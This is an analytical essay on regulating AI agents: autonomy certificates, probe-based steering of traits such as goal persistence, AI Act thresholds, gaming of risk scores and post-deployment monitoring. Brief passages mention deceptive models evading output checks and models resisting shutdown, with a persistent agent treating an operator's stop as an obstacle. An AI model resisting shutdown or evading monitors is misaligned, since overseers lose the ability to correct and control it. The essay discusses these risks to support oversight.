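*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, proposes autonomy certificates, which would limit an agent's autonomy but no other dimension of its profile. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

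To get an autonomy certificate, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The independent body could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the argument.

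Feng, McDonald and Zhang see several uses for certificates. Evaluators could focus on long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and on when agents ask for help at levels 2 and 3. Certificates could also help companies decide which agents to combine. If every agent in a group is at level 1, they all wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents may communicate too little for anyone to steer or check them.

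A certificate would become invalid if the developer changed the agent's specifications or environment. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would have to apply again, though a minor update could get a faster review. Requiring a new application is right in principle, but it could be expensive. A company that adjusts its prompts every week would need 52 reviews a year, so the independent body would have to define which changes are too small to require one.

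Limiting an agent's autonomy doesn't necessarily limit the harm it can do. A level 4 agent can do damage if its user approves payments without reading the requests, while a level 5 program that only adds up figures is harmless. An autonomy certificate therefore needs to show the agent's tools and environment as prominently as its level.

### Limiting agency inside the model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, by Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, proposes measuring agency inside the model and reducing it if it's too high. Boddy and Joseph argue that existing benchmarks confuse agency with intelligence, because they mostly record whether an agent finishes its tasks.

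They propose three dimensions as a starting point because these appear most often in the literature. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, whatever each task requires. Independent operation is how far it gets without continuous oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy but not its aim.

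To measure these, researchers would train probes on a model's internal activity while it works through scenarios that take several steps. That activity is a long list of numbers, and a probe finds a direction in it that goes with more or less of some property. Adding to the activity along that direction should increase the property, and subtracting should reduce it:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

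Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction for persistence is (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8, or 2.6. Setting α to −2 adds −2 times the direction to the activity, which becomes (1.8, −0.6), and the reading falls to 0.6. In the proposal, one probe supplies the direction and a second takes the reading. A controller keeps adjusting α until the reading reaches a target that someone sets on a slider from −1 to 1.

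Boddy and Joseph think this would be harder for a deceptive model to evade than checks on its output, because the probes work on what happens inside the model. Operators could also choose a different setting for each job. An agent running critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, to make it reliable. A research assistant might have more independence.

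The infrastructure example is a little worrying because a very persistent agent could treat an operator's attempt to stop it as one more obstacle. Some models have resisted being shut down, which is part of the case for limiting agency. Low independence might prevent such resistance, but only if independence can be adjusted separately from persistence.

Nobody has shown that this method works for traits such as persistence. The paper contains no experiment, and it says the approach still needs testing across different fields and types of agent. Its main evidence is a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change what a chatbot assumed about its user's age, gender, education and social class. That makes the method plausible, but a user's age is a fairly simple fact for a model to represent, while persistence is a pattern of behaviour that may last for hours and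 depend on many parts of the model.

In a first experiment, researchers could turn down the persistence slider and give the model short questions and tasks with obstacles. If it answered the questions as well as before but gave up earlier on the tasks with obstacles, the slider would be changing persistence rather than ability. The researchers would then have to check that rigidity and independence hadn't also changed.

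Comparing models would be harder. The proposal measures α in standard deviations of the probe's reading on a set of test scenarios, which is meant to give the sliders the same meaning on every model. However, one standard deviation could be a larger change in behaviour for one model than for another, just as one standard deviation in height is more centimetres for adults than for newborn babies. A legal limit of 0.2 might therefore restrict one company's model more than another's. A regulator would also need access to the model's internals, and anyone able to download and run a model themselves could remove the controller.

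Boddy and Joseph suggest four uses for the measurements. Regulators could require tests before deployment, similar to crash tests, to check that an agent stays within its limits when someone tries to make it exceed them. Regulators could also set different limits for different fields. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency in sensitive work. Governments could set absolute ceilings above which a company would have to stop development or deployment.

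Setting an absolute ceiling takes more evidence than pricing insurance. An insurer can start with a rough measure and correct its prices as claims come in, and those claims would provide some of the missing evidence on whether high scores predict harm. A ceiling has to be about right from the start, because one set too high may fail to prevent a catastrophe and one set too low bans useful products.

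### What the law uses instead

The European Union's AI Act mentions autonomy but doesn't set a threshold for it. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", without dividing those levels or attaching duties to them. Annex XIII includes a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. But the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception.

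For most other systems, the Act's duties depend on what people use them for. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it asks a recruiter about every candidate or rejects candidates on its own. Liu and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't account for agents because it came out before they were common. Agents can still fall under the Act's general definition of an AI system, but it has no separate tier for them.

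Illinois's SB 315 uses a developer's revenue as a threshold. Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do and access before they deploy it, and that they keep people accountable for it, but it doesn't provide a score that triggers a duty.

None of these sets a threshold for agency, and there are good reasons for that. Two auditors working from a company's records should get nearly the same figure for its revenue or training compute, but for most sets of agency dimensions, nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Training compute also stays the same once training ends, while a user can change an agent's autonomy with one setting. And there is no good evidence yet that any particular level of agency predicts harm, so a legislator would have trouble defending a threshold in court.

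Compute does not measure how a model is deployed, since it is the same whether the model summarises articles or pays invoices. Revenue is even less closely related to the danger, although using it helps spare small firms from expensive duties. Legislators have chosen thresholds that are easy to check rather than ones that would describe an agent's risk more closely.

### Cliffs and gaming

Two nearly identical agents get different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. OWASP considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High, but not the difference between 9.4 and 9.7. If a law applied to agents scoring 7.0 or more, small scoring errors would decide many cases. Suppose assessors' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. An agent whose correct score is 6.8 would then have about a 34% chance of scoring 7.0 or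 more, which would give its owner a reason to request a second assessment.

Companies will also try to get below the threshold. This is fine if they do it by making the agent safer, as when the shop in the earlier example starts requiring its approval for every refund. But a company may find it easier to lower the score without reducing the danger, such as by deleting the agent's memory or describing weak safeguards as strong. Combining scores creates more opportunities to do this, because a company can offset a dangerous property with several harmless ones.

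ARC's use of the highest score prevents that kind of trade, but a company could still try to get a lower tier by dividing one agent into several. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any agent in it. If one agent reads the emails, another decides on the refund and a third sends the payment, each may look less risky than the original. The payment agent should still score 3 for its authority to act, but an assessor could score it lower because it only follows another agent's instructions. Scoring the whole group as a single system would prevent this.

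### Change after deployment

An agent can also cross a threshold without anyone reassessing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users can greatly increase its efficacy, even if the underlying model stays the same. They recommend regularly reassessing each deployment, but it isn't clear when an agent has changed enough to count as a different one.

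Engin and Hand propose "dimensional governance". They would keep legal categories but monitor how each system moves along three underlying dimensions: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without people) and accountability (who is responsible for the results).

One of their examples is an AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, people make the decisions and everyone knows who is responsible. As the city relies on the system more, it does more in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. Perhaps no single update would have prompted anyone to reclassify the system.

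They suggest watching for turning points. One comes when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. If a team can check 300 outputs a day and the agent starts producing 2,000, at least 85% will go unchecked. Another comes when people start treating the system's advice as the decision. A hospital could track this by recording how often doctors overrule a diagnostic program. If the rate falls from 20% to 2% in a year, the program may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it, so the hospital should investigate before deciding whether the doctors or the program is making the diagnoses.

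Engin and Hand compare their approach to credit scoring. Lenders continuously score borrowers, then tighten or relax the threshold for a loan as the economy changes. Lenders can do this well because they later learn who repaid. But regulators don't have equivalent records for agents, so they would adjust thresholds with much less information.

Engin and Hand recognise that frequent changes would also create uncertainty for companies. They compare the choice to a problem in statistics, where a model that is too rigid misses real patterns and one that is too flexible reacts to noise. They also admit that measuring a system's position on each dimension is still difficult. They suggest letting fixed legal tiers, such as those in the AI Act, set the minimum requirements and using the dimensions to adjust oversight within each tier.

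The case for bright lines is strongest when waiting for evidence could be disastrous, or when the regulator is too small to investigate every agent. Companies can plan around a fixed rule, and inspectors can enforce it without debating each case. A regulator could get some of the flexibility that Engin and Hand want by reviewing the line on a set date each year, so companies would know when it might change.

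For now, a bright-line rule seems easier to defend if it covers a specific permission rather than a total score. A rule that no agent may issue a prescription without a doctor's approval doesn't need weights or a scale with equal steps, and a hospital couldn't get around it by giving the agent better logs. An inspector can check the agent's settings and then try to make it issue a prescription without approval. However, the rule would miss dangers that nobody had listed, and it wouldn't guarantee that the doctor reads each request.
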